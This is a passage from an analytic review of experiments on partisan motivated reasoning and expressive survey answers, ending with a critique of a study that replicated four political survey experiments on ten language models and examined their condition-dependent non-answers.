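The explanations have different practical consequences. A communicator could persuade someone who distrusts scientists by finding a source that person trusts, but would have to change the goals of someone who is protecting a belief. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence on whether directional reasoning about climate change is common or rare. They say that to demonstrate it, researchers must show that a person has a directional goal and processes information to achieve it. They name the energy law experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook as one of the few that manipulated goals, but worry that its directional prompt encouraged people to cheer for their party.

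Their account of accuracy motivation is too strict in one respect. They say that people who want only the truth evaluate a report on climate change independently of their prior belief about it. But the reader in the worked example wants only the truth, and her belief about deterrence properly affects how sound she thinks the study is.

Some motives may be undetectable by any experiment. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) summarises an argument that Little made earlier that year. Suppose one person is 80 per cent sure that deterrence works after years of reading, and another is 80 per cent sure because he likes the idea. If the second person's wish affected only his starting belief, both will respond identically to all later evidence. An experiment that presents new evidence can therefore detect a motive only if the motive affects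 how people process that evidence.

This result also means that a biased rating fully explained by prior beliefs could still stem from a motive, because those beliefs might themselves have come from wishful thinking. Little and Nunnari consider such a motive less harmful in the long run, since people who process new evidence properly will eventually agree if they receive enough of it.

### Kahan's defence of his design

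Kahan accepts that many experiments cannot separate motive from Bayesian reasoning, but thinks a well-designed one can. In the design he recommends, all participants judge the same piece of evidence, and researchers vary what accepting it would mean for each participant's political group. They then compare how much weight the groups give it.

In one experiment, participants read about a scientist with excellent credentials who considered global warming either a high or a low risk. They were much more likely to call the scientist an expert when the scientist held the usual position among people who shared their cultural outlook. Kahan treats this judgement as a measure of the likelihood ratio, or weight as evidence, that they gave the scientist's opinion. On this view, group loyalty determines both what people already believe and how they weigh new evidence, so their prior beliefs only seem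 to influence the weight.

The experiment alone does not establish this, because it has the same structure as the worked example, with an expert in place of a sound study. The example also shows that a rating is a poor measure of a likelihood ratio. The two readers disagree by 26 points about whether a study finding deterrence is sound, yet both multiply their odds of deterrence by 7/3.

One of Kahan's two better arguments, which he also makes in a blog post, is that people divide along political lines even on unfamiliar issues. In experiments on nanotechnology, a subject on which most people had no opinion, participants who were given information about it split along those lines. They could hardly have been defending an existing belief about nanotechnology. But they had beliefs about industry and other new technologies, and could reasonably have relied on those.

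The other argument comes from a 2015 experiment on geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract global warming. People who favoured free markets rated evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering than after reading that emissions needed tighter limits. People who were suspicious of markets found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering. A possible remedy is not evidence about whether the planet is warming, so it should not have changed their beliefs about warming, but it did change what accepting the evidence would mean for their politics. Of Kahan's examples, this one supports motive most strongly. Trust could also explain the result, since supporters of free markets may have become less suspicious of climate researchers who were not asking for regulation.

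### Evidence of known reliability

Another approach is to show people evidence of known strength, calculate what they should believe after seeing it, and compare this with what they do believe. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues gave 501 Americans 16 political statements, half of them favourable to each party if true. One was that unemployment under Donald Trump had fallen to a 17-year low. Participants rated how likely each statement was to be true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two-thirds of the time. Later they rated each statement again.

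A signal of TRUE should double the odds that a statement is true. Someone who began at 60 per cent has prior odds of 3:2 and should finish at 3:1, or 75 per cent. A politically biased person would finish above 75 per cent if the signal was politically favourable, or below it if the signal was unfavourable.

Tappin and colleagues tested whether such bias was greater among analytic thinkers, as the original data table experiment suggested it was among people good with numbers. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. People with higher scores ended up somewhat closer to the benchmark (a rank correlation of −0.20 between score and average distance from it). They responded more to favourable signals and less to unfavourable ones than low scorers did, but mainly because low scorers had the opposite bias, moving too far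 on unfavourable signals and not far enough on favourable ones.

Participants may not have believed that the signals were right two-thirds of the time, so in a second study Tappin and colleagues asked 1,004 people to estimate how reliable the signals were and calculated the benchmark from each person's own estimate. Participants now changed their beliefs too little overall, but the high scorers were again closer to the benchmark, and there was little sign that they treated favourable and unfavourable signals differently.

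These results are good evidence that analytic thinkers do not generally distort simple information to suit their party. They are weaker evidence about ordinary political argument, where nobody states how reliable the evidence is and people may find it easier to make excuses. The statements also concerned less entrenched issues than gun control and affirmative action, on which Taber and Lodge found the most knowledgeable people to be the most biased.

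### Messages that should change nothing

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) controls for prior belief by fitting the message to each participant's belief. One question was about the American murder and manslaughter rate, which was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office. Participants guessed the 2016 rate by giving the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the true rate was equally likely to be above or below.

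They then read a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

Suppose a Democrat guesses 50 per million and reads that the answer is greater. She thinks the answer has an even chance of being greater than 50, so True News and Fake News each had an even chance of sending this message. The likelihood ratio is 1, and she learns nothing about the source. The same is true of a Republican who guesses 70. However far apart their prior beliefs are, neither has reason to trust one message more than the other. But the Republican may like reading that crime rose more than he expected under Obama more than the Democrat likes reading the same about her own guess.

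Thaler's model adds this motive to Bayes' rule:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + log [P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ [m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. T and F stand for True News and Fake News, x is the message, and p is the probability the participant assigned to True News before reading the message. The function m measures how much the participant would like the message to be true or false, and φ measures how susceptible the participant is to such wishes. In this design the middle term is log 1 = 0. If φ is also zero, the participant's probability for True News stays at p after any message, so any consistent difference in how the participant judges welcome and unwelcome messages comes from the last term.

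Thaler tested nine politicized topics on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, including racial discrimination, climate change, refugees and gun laws. The main analysis covered 897 people who preferred one of the two parties. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News when it favoured their party, with a margin of error of about 1 point. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Compared with messages on neutral topics, people trusted welcome political messages 3.7 points more and unwelcome ones 4.8 points less.

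This gap is modest. A person who would otherwise say 50 per cent would say 54.5 per cent after a welcome message and 45.5 per cent after an unwelcome one. The motive then has the same effect as weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 2 for the signals in Tappin and colleagues' first study.

Half the participants could also revise their guess. They were more likely to follow the message when it favoured their party, and Thaler found that their trust in the message explained almost all of this effect. On average, the messages moved people's guesses further from the average guess, although they contained no information about the source. On political topics, participants trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones. People who had guessed too high often wanted the answer to be high, and a message saying it was higher still could only come from Fake News.

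The argument requires the first guess to be the person's true median. If a Republican's first guess were lower than he really believed, he would have good reason to trust a message saying "greater". Thaler found similar results among people whose guess was exactly midway between the upper and lower limits they gave, so confusion between a median and an average is unlikely to explain the results. It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily and thought of more reasons favouring their party when they saw the question again. However, they spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, and a replication a year later confirmed the main results. Thaler's experiment is the best evidence here that a political motive affects how people process information about facts.

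Thaler's method needs a question with a numerical answer. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tried another way to find out how far a person's beliefs should move. According to Little and Nunnari, the study compared how much people changed their beliefs when told something as a fact and when asked to suppose it. People changed their beliefs less in response to the fact, especially if it was unfavourable. This would be a sign of motive if they accepted the fact as true, but they could also have responded less because they doubted it, which they had no need to do when only supposing it.

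### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari used a property of Bayes' rule that holds for any kind of evidence. A person who receives two pieces of information multiplies the prior odds by two likelihood ratios, and the order does not affect the result. This is true even if one piece changes how the other should be interpreted, as long as the person eventually has both.

If people are motivated to side with their party, its endorsement should affect them more when they see it before an argument than after. Suppose a Democrat reads an argument against a ballot measure. If she already knows that Democrats support the measure, she may dismiss the argument. If she learns of their support later, she had no reason to resist the argument when she read it.

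In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real ballot measures, such as a Colorado proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could show supporters from either party without deceiving anyone. Participants gave an initial opinion on each measure, then saw two supporters from one party, two opponents from the other, and a short argument for or against the measure. The endorsements and the argument appeared in random order.

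Participants showed all the familiar signs of bias. They rated an argument about 10 points higher out of 100 when it agreed with their initial opinion. They said they were 12 points more likely to vote for the measure when the endorsements came from their own party rather than the other, and 5.5 points more likely when given a favourable argument rather than an unfavourable one. But the endorsements did not matter more when they came first. Their estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller in that order, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Seeing the endorsements first also did not make participants better at remembering arguments that suited their party.

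This is good evidence that people can follow a party and give biased ratings without distorting the information they read next, but weaker evidence that parties never cause such distortion. Little and Nunnari assume that people do not reconsider an argument after learning who supports the measure. If people did, a motivated participant could reach the same opinion in either order. The test also detects only a motive that the endorsement creates. Someone who has long wanted stricter gun laws brings that wish to every argument, whether it comes before or after the endorsement. Little and Nunnari deliberately chose measures without a strong partisan history, while Thaler used topics on which participants already had a side, which may explain why only Thaler found a political motive.

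Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a clean test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that earlier studies had not managed this. Little and Nunnari came close in their second experiment, which randomly assigned another 1,500 people to argue for or against ballot measures, paid a bonus for persuasive arguments, and did not mention the parties. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, and others learned it afterwards. All participants wrote their argument before giving a final opinion.

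This time it mattered when people learned which side they would argue. Among those who learned it after reading, people who argued for a measure were 7.1 points more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was 11.8 points. Sides were assigned at random, so prior beliefs cannot explain the 4.7 points that knowing in advance added.

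Selective reading seems to account for part of this. While reading, people who knew they would argue in favour became about 2 points more favourable relative to people who knew they would argue against, about half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use information that helped their side if they knew it would help when they read it. Little and Nunnari had not planned these two analyses in detail, and their planned test of memory gave no clear result. People who learned their side early also had two occasions to move towards it, when they learned it and when they wrote, which may explain another part of the effect.

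Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may activate motivated reasoning more than partisanship does, and suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. That suggestion is speculative because the experiments included no politicians. Still, a participant who only rates a policy may have less reason to process information selectively than someone who must defend it.

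A simulated sample could match human ratings of congenial and uncongenial evidence through prior beliefs alone. To reproduce human motivated reasoning, simulated partisans would also have to trust Thaler's uninformative messages about nine points more when the messages favour their party. They would have to show an order effect after being assigned a side to argue, but not after reading party endorsements.

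## What payment for correct answers changes

Motive and prior belief both explain biased beliefs, but some people may not hold the beliefs they report. In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the American National Election Study asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats said it had got better, according to figures that Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) cite in *You Cannot be Serious*.

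To find out how many such answers are sincere, researchers pay some respondents for being correct. Payment usually narrows the gap between the parties, so ordinary surveys probably exaggerate how much partisans disagree about facts. Estimates of the exaggeration range from a small share of the gap to more than two-thirds of it.

### Why a partisan answer may not be a belief

Suppose a Democrat answered in 1988 that unemployment had got worse. She may have believed it, or she may have known that it had fallen and not wanted to give Reagan the credit. The second case would be expressive responding, which means giving an answer that signals loyalty instead of what one believes. She may also have had no idea and guessed, assuming that things get worse under Republicans.

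An offer of money for correct answers gives a partisan no new information about unemployment, but she can expect to lose the payment if she gives a loyal answer she thinks is wrong. If payment narrows the party gap, some of the unpaid answers were probably not firm beliefs. The change is only a rough measure of expressive responding, though, because money may also make people search their memories for longer or guess more carefully, which would narrow the gap even if nobody had misreported anything. A dollar may also be too little to persuade a loyal partisan to credit the other side.

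Paying for correct answers also does little to discourage blind guesses. If the Democrat has no idea what happened to unemployment, her party's answer seems as likely to earn the money as any other, so she may as well give it. Paying a smaller amount for "don't know" gives her a reason to admit that she doesn't know. Suppose there are three possible answers, a correct one earns $1, and "don't know" earns 40 cents. A blind guess is worth 33 cents on average, so she does better to say "don't know". If she is 60 per cent sure of an answer, she does better to give it, because it is worth 60 cents on average.

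*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Americans knew little about politics, as earlier research had found, but were often aware of how little they knew. Many partisan answers in surveys may therefore be guesses rather than lies or beliefs.

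### Questions about the economy

Prior, Sood and Khanna ran two nationally representative surveys while George W. Bush was president, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five questions about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004 some respondents, chosen at random, earned $1 for each correct answer, and in 2008 some earned $2. A time limit on each question made answers hard to look up.

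For a Republican, a congenial error was one that made the economy look better than it was, and for a Democrat, one that made it look worse. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones.

| Share of partisans' answers | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct answers | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.1% | 28.7% |

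Payment reduced the bias by almost half, from 11.5 to 6.1 points. This 5.4-point reduction has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the whole bias.

In 2008 a third group received no money, only a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the researchers. Bias was 9.9 points in the unpaid group, 3.8 in the paid group and 3.4 in the group that read the message. Because the message reduced bias about as much as paying $2 per correct answer, most of the people who changed their answers were probably not determined to mislead anyone. Prior and colleagues think that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless something prompts them not to.

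Half of the 2008 respondents saw questions that named President Bush. Naming him seemed to increase the bias and halve the effect of the payment and the message, but both differences could be due to chance.

Respondents who knew more about politics were more biased than those who knew less only if they had received neither money nor the message. Taber and Lodge had also found more bias among better-informed people when they rated arguments, and attributed it to their having more objections to raise. On factual questions, well-informed people may just be better at recognising which answer makes their party look good.

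### Payment after the data table

Participants in the gun control data table experiment could also show bias either by misreading the table or by reading it correctly and then refusing to give the unwelcome answer. To separate the two, Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, offered some participants an extra 10 cents for a correct answer, but only after the table had disappeared from the screen. By then the offer could not affect how they had read the table. Participants who received the offer remembered the numbers no better than those who did not.

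Their first two studies included 1,290 people who had passed a short numeracy test and had an opinion on banning concealed handguns.

| Correct answers | Uncongenial result | Congenial result |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a ban, unpaid | 41.0% | 55.5% |
| Supporters of a ban, paid | 57.0% | 53.1% |
| Opponents of a ban, unpaid | 42.6% | 54.6% |
| Opponents of a ban, paid | 40.1% | 54.0% |

When participants were paid 10 cents for a correct answer, the bias among supporters of a ban disappeared, and all of the change came from those who saw the unwelcome result. Payment made no difference among opponents. A third study used a more representative sample and showed all participants the result they would not like. Payment raised the share of correct answers among supporters from 25.6 to 32.5 per cent and again made no difference among opponents. These estimates are imprecise, with a margin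 of error of 18 points on the 18-point fall in supporters' bias in the first two studies and 9 points on the 7-point rise in their correct answers in the third.

Khanna and Sood conclude that opponents of a ban really did misread the table in a biased way. But many participants probably never worked out what the table showed. An unsure opponent might honestly guess from his existing beliefs about guns, and payment would not change that guess. In the third study, only 10 per cent of unpaid participants were both wrong and certain that they were right.

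Khanna and Sood also used a table about raising the minimum wage, with percentages in place of counts. Among opponents of a raise, the gap was 27 points without payment and 16 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Supporters of a raise were 11 points less likely to be right when the result suited them, which neither biased reading nor biased answering would produce. They suggest that some participants may have assumed the rows were in the same order as in the gun control table.

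After answering the gun control question, participants in the first two studies rated how well done and how convincing the research was, from 0 to 10. Unpaid participants rated it 0.08 points higher when they liked the result, while paid participants rated it 0.42 points higher. Khanna and Sood suggest that people who had been paid to admit an unwelcome result made up for it by criticising the research. This is plausible, because some participants may give wrong answers to express disbelief in the data, and paid participants would forfeit money by doing so. But Khanna and Sood do not test whether the two figures differ. The difference is about a third of a point, and their statistics imply a margin of error of about half a point, so a larger experiment is needed to test the hypothesis that payment shifts bias from answers to ratings.

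Khanna and Sood did not pay for the ratings, because a rating has no correct value to reward. Most of the measures in Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis have no correct value either, so payment experiments show little about how much of the average partisan bias effect is sincere.

### Payment before the data table

An offer made before people see the table could affect both how they read it and how they answer, so it should reduce bias at least as much as a later offer. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) tested this in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*. In May 2021 they showed 3,050 Americans a table about whether COVID-19 cases rose or fell in cities that required masks. Two-thirds knew in advance that a correct answer would earn them $1.

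About 42 per cent of respondents answered correctly whether or not they were offered money. Perhaps the table was too difficult for those who did not know how to compare proportions, even when they were offered a dollar.

Chung and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that payment did not make people much more accurate, but the effect on bias is less clear. They measured how well the result suited each participant on a continuous scale. Among unpaid participants of average numeracy, an increase of one standard deviation on this scale raised the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points among paid participants. The difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 5 points, so the data are compatible with payment either removing the bias or leaving it unchanged.

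In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues found that payment reduced bias by 24 to 30 points among conservatives but increased it by 15 points among liberals who were good with numbers. They compare this with Khanna and Sood's finding that payment affected only one side, but in that study the affected side was supporters of a handgun ban, who lean left. The two results point in opposite directions, so there is little reason to think that either side is generally more responsive to money.

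Participants who took the numeracy test after seeing the table showed a clear bias, while those who took it before showed none. This gives some support to the objection that Stagnaro and colleagues made people more careful by testing numeracy first, although a partisan gap still appeared in their experiment.

### Gaps that payment barely changes

Peterson and Iyengar (2021) reach a different conclusion in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*. They asked about facts that politicians were disputing at the time. Dolan (2020) describes the procedure in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. The 2,700 participants judged statements such as the claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Before judging each statement, they chose one of five news articles to read, from a left-leaning source, a right-leaning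 source, a specialist source or one of two mainstream sources. Some participants, chosen at random, were paid for correct answers.

Payment narrowed the party gap in answers "only modestly" and did not change which sources people chose. Those choices matched what participants read outside the survey, according to browsing records from 855 of them. Peterson and Iyengar conclude that most partisans sincerely believe the inaccurate things they report.

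The same two researchers used this design again in July 2020 for *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, with 1,447 Democrats and Republicans and payments of 25 cents or $1. Without payment, the parties differed by an average of 29 percentage points on questions about COVID-19. The 25-cent payment raised correct answers by one point, which could be chance, and the $1 payment raised them by three. On other subjects, including immigration and unemployment, the unpaid gap was 32 points, and payment raised correct answers by four or five.

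A four-point rise in correct answers may reflect a larger fall in the gap between the parties. If the whole rise came from whichever party disliked the correct answer, and that party made up half the sample, its members would have improved by eight points, and the gap would have fallen by a quarter, from 32 points to 24.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, put the fall in the party gap in the 2021 paper at a third. Prior and colleagues found a fall of almost half, with a wide margin of error, and concluded that partisan bias about the economy was considerably smaller than people had thought. The 2021 paper and Prior and colleagues' study differ more in how the results are described than in the results themselves. The difference in results may come from the questions. Few people know the size of the federal debt, so many answers to that question are guesses, which are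 easy to change. Someone who has heard for years that the other party steals elections, and has just read an article from a trusted source, is more likely to have a belief to report.

Payment can help show whether people believe an answer, but not why they believe it. The 2020 study acknowledges that a sincere belief need not come from a political motive.

### Inflation forecasts around the 2024 election

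The largest effect of payment comes from a question nobody could answer with certainty. Rholes and Wabitsch collected 2,017 responses from Americans asked to forecast inflation over the next year, first in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in March 2025, after Donald Trump had taken office. Everyone received a second payment a year later, which was either a fixed $4 or up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecast had been.

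With the fixed payment, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7 to 11.6 per cent between the two surveys, while Republicans' fell from 6.0 per cent to −2.1 per cent, a forecast of falling prices. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70 per cent. The difference between their averages was no longer statistically significant, but the distributions still differed, especially among people pessimistic about the economy.

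Participants also saw the Federal Reserve's projections and then gave a second forecast. Democrats and Republicans seemed to learn different amounts from the same projections when they weren't paid for accuracy, but this difference largely disappeared when they were. Researchers who don't pay for accuracy could therefore mistake expressive answers for a bias in how people process information.

Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the party gap to cheap talk, meaning answers people give because nothing depends on them. But payment probably did more than make people honest, because paid forecasts were closer to those of professional economists. This suggests some people thought harder about inflation or gave more weight to what experts expected. Someone who had never considered the question may have had no belief to hide until payment gave them a reason to form one.

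A simulated sample meant to replace an ordinary survey would have to reproduce unpaid answers, including expressive ones. On Prior and colleagues' questions, congenial errors would have to be about 11 percentage points more common than uncongenial ones. A sample meant to show what people believe would have to reproduce the paid answers, with a difference of about 6 points. Mentioning money in the prompt may not turn the first kind of sample into the second, because a language model has nothing to gain from it. Researchers would have to check by comparing the model's answers with those of people who were paid.

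## Four human studies repeated on ten language models

Pate and colleagues repeated four of the experiments described above, on party endorsements and politicized science, with ten language models to test whether the models respond to motives as people do. The four were the energy law experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, the fracking and nanotube experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, the drilling and DREAM Act experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, and Mullinix's experiment on tax cuts and education. None of the models followed the human results closely across all four experiments, and seven left too many questions unanswered in at least two.

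Pate and colleagues conclude that base language models may not emulate human motivated reasoning. The results are good evidence against using these models, prompted this way, as substitutes for survey respondents, but weak evidence about whether models can reason in a motivated way. This is because more than half of the conditions assume the respondent has a party, and the models had none.

### The models and their prompts

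The ten models are two each from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and o3-mini), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash), Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku), Mistral (Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 4) and Alibaba (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B). The newer model in each pair is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers.

The four experiments have 73 conditions in total. Pate and colleagues gave the models the original motivating instructions, including the statement in some conditions of the energy law experiment that respondents would have to justify their party affiliation. They requested 44 to 58 replies per condition, or 3,574 from each model, compared with 8,558 human participants.

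### Comparing rankings with Kendall's tau

Pate and colleagues mostly used Kendall's tau to compare a model with people. It measures how similarly two sets of numbers rank the same items, which here are the conditions of an experiment. In this invented example, the numbers are average support for a bill on a seven-point scale.

| Condition | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Own party supports the bill | 5.4 | 5.3 |
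| Both parties support it | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| No endorsement | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Other party supports it | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Four conditions make six pairs. People and the model agree on the order of five pairs, such as more support with no endorsement than when the other party supports the bill. They disagree on one pair, since people liked the bill best when only their own party supported it and the model liked it best when both did. With C pairs in the same order, D in the opposite order and n conditions,

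τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Tau does not measure the size of the differences. The people in the example vary by 1.2 points across the conditions and the model by 0.3, but tau would be the same if the model varied by 0.03. So a high tau would not show that a model responds to endorsements as strongly as people do.

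### How closely the models matched people

The highest tau for opinions was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini in the energy law experiment. This means that about three-quarters of the pairs of conditions were in the same order for the model as for the human participants. If both sets of averages follow bell curves, this tau corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.74. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.424 in the same experiment.

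Most of the other results were weaker, and many were close to zero. Qwen2.5's scores ranged from 0.075 in the tax and education experiment to 0.314 in the drilling and DREAM Act experiment. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.032 and −0.2 in the same two experiments. Weak results are hard to interpret because the experiments have so few conditions. The energy law experiment has 14 conditions besides its control, so tau must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Mistral Small 4's 0.297 is compatible with either no agreement or fairly good agreement.

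In two experiments, Pate and colleagues also checked whether the models' responses shifted in the same direction as people's. They coded each condition as a significant rise from the control group, a significant fall, or neither, and counted how often each model's codes matched the human ones.

| Matching conditions | Energy law (of 14) | Drilling and DREAM Act (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 4 |
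| o3-mini | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | 8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | – |

The proportion of matches ranges from 0.167 to 0.714. But in groups of about 50, significance varies too much by chance to serve as a standard. If an endorsement raises human support by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 50 people in each group would find a significant rise about 32 per cent of the time. Two such experiments would both find it 10 per cent of the time and both miss it 47 per cent of the time, so their codes would match only 57 per cent of the time.

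A model could do even worse if its replies to each prompt hardly vary, because the same rise in points will then almost always be significant. The model's code will match the human one only when the human experiment also reaches significance, which happens 32 per cent of the time, even though the model has reproduced the effect exactly. This may partly explain the low counts in the drilling and DREAM Act experiment.

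The energy law counts may have another problem. Pate and colleagues' appendix labels the group with an accuracy prompt and no endorsement as the control, but the original control group had no accuracy prompt either. If Pate and colleagues measured the models' changes from the group their appendix labels as the control, the directions of those changes are not comparable with the original study's. Tau would hardly be affected, because switching control groups shifts every condition's change by the same amount.

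### What a perfect simulation would score

Human averages contain sampling error, so even a perfect simulation would not reach a tau of 1. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 70 people (roughly the size of a group in the energy law experiment) typically differs from the true average by 0.18 points. If the true averages of the conditions also have a standard deviation of 0.18, half of the variance among the observed averages is noise. A model that gave every true average would then have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with the observed averages, and a tau of 0.5.

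On those assumptions, GPT-4o mini's 0.529 would be as good as anyone could expect. The endorsements in the energy law experiment probably had larger effects than assumed, which would raise the ceiling, but Pate and colleagues do not estimate one. Mullinix's data are public, so they could have estimated a ceiling for the tax and education experiment by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves and calculating tau between the halves.

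The tax and education experiment had about 190 people in each condition, so its averages are more reliable, but its tau has another problem. Pate and colleagues calculated it by ranking all 20 averages together, ten for tax cuts and ten for the education law. Of the 190 possible pairs, 100 compare a tax condition with an education condition, and the order within those pairs depends heavily on which policy the respondent prefers, whatever the motive.

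A model could rank the ten tax conditions exactly as people did, and the ten education conditions too, and still have a tau of −0.05. This would happen if people preferred every version of one policy and the model preferred every version of the other, because they would then agree on 90 pairs and disagree on 100. The science experiment has the same problem because it mixes fracking and nanotubes. The drilling and DREAM Act experiment largely avoids it, because Pate and colleagues used changes from each policy's own control group.

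In the energy law experiment, random variation in the models' replies does not fully explain their mismatch with people. GPT-4o mini's ranking of the conditions had a tau of 0.808 with Mixtral's and 0.746 with o3-mini's, both higher than any model's tau with people. Models from two developers therefore responded to the endorsements and prompts in a similar way that differed from people's. In the drilling and DREAM Act experiment, however, the models mostly disagreed with one another as well.

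### Missing answers

Pate and colleagues excluded a model from an experiment when it gave too few answers in at least one condition, which removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5 answered enough questions in all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did not answer enough in any. Some replies were statements that an AI model has no opinions on such issues.

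In 17 of the 18 excluded cases, the missing answers were spread across the conditions more unevenly than chance would explain. In the energy law experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when told it would have to justify its party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when given no motivating instruction. In the drilling and DREAM Act experiment, six models often gave no answer in the control conditions, which asked for an opinion without supplying any arguments and served as the baseline for measuring change.

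If a model refuses to answer more often in one condition than in another, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a model would answer a question with 3 half the time and 6 half the time, whatever the prompt. In one condition it always answers, and its average is 4.5. In another, the wording makes it refuse whenever it would have answered 3, so the remaining answers average 6. A researcher who ignored the refusals would report that the wording raised support by 1.5 points.

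Pate and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their suggestion that models may be usable as substitutes for people if researchers keep to certain settings, such as non-controversial topics. In the science experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's missing answers were concentrated on carbon nanotubes, which few people argue about, and not on fracking. Gemini 2.0 Flash had trouble in just one condition, also about nanotubes. In the tax and education experiment, no feature of the conditions explained the gaps. A researcher would therefore have to check each model in each condition and could not rely on choosing a non-controversial topic.

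It is also unclear whether reasoning models refuse more often than others. Pate and colleagues point out that four of the five reasoning models failed to answer enough questions in at least two experiments, but so did three of the five other models. Some of the reasoning models' missing answers may not be refusals. In preliminary tests, these models often failed to produce an answer within 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), so Pate and colleagues gave them a higher limit, but a few may still have run out of tokens.

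The study's best-supported finding is that refusals depend on the condition. This holds regardless of which humans the models are compared with or how one measures agreement, and this pattern would affect any survey experiment that used these models with the same prompts.

### Asking for reasons

The main prompt asked only for numbers. In a further test, Pate and colleagues told the five models without built-in reasoning to give their reasons before the final answer. The models then answered far more often, and the number of their 20 opinion analyses excluded for too many missing answers fell from seven to three. Answers were still missing in the control conditions. With no arguments to read, GPT-4o mini failed to answer the DREAM Act question in 18 of 47 replies, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Pate and colleagues later dropped, failed to answer it in all 47.

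The match with people did not improve. GPT-4o mini's tau in the energy law experiment fell from 0.529 to 0.384. In the drilling and DREAM Act experiment, Qwen2.5's tau fell from a significantly positive 0.314 to −0.16, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was −0.41. These estimates are noisy, but a model that resembles people under only one wording of the reply instruction is little use for predicting people's answers.

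Pate and colleagues argue that asking for reasons is not an accuracy prompt, because the model only has to state its reasons, not defend them. The distinction makes sense for people, who think harder when they expect someone to challenge them, but a language model may not treat the two instructions differently. If it does not, the request for reasons added an accuracy prompt to every condition, including those meant to encourage party loyalty.

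### Arguments and opinions

In two of the experiments, participants also rated the strength of an argument for the policy and an argument against it. Pate and colleagues subtracted the second rating from the first and used tau to measure how closely this difference tracked support for the policy across conditions. Among people, tau was 0.788 in the drilling and DREAM Act experiment and 0.904 in the tax and education experiment. Every model scored lower with the main prompt, but asking the models for reasons changed this considerably.

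| Tau between argument ratings and opinion | Drilling and DREAM Act, numbers only | Drilling and DREAM Act, reasons first | Tax and education, numbers only | Tax and education, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.526 | 0.790 | 0.388 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.377 | 0.606 | 0.392 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.649 | 0.737 | 0.308 | 0.660 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | – | 0.717 | – | 0.270 |
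| Qwen2.5 | 0.470 | 0.446 | 0.418 | 0.684 |

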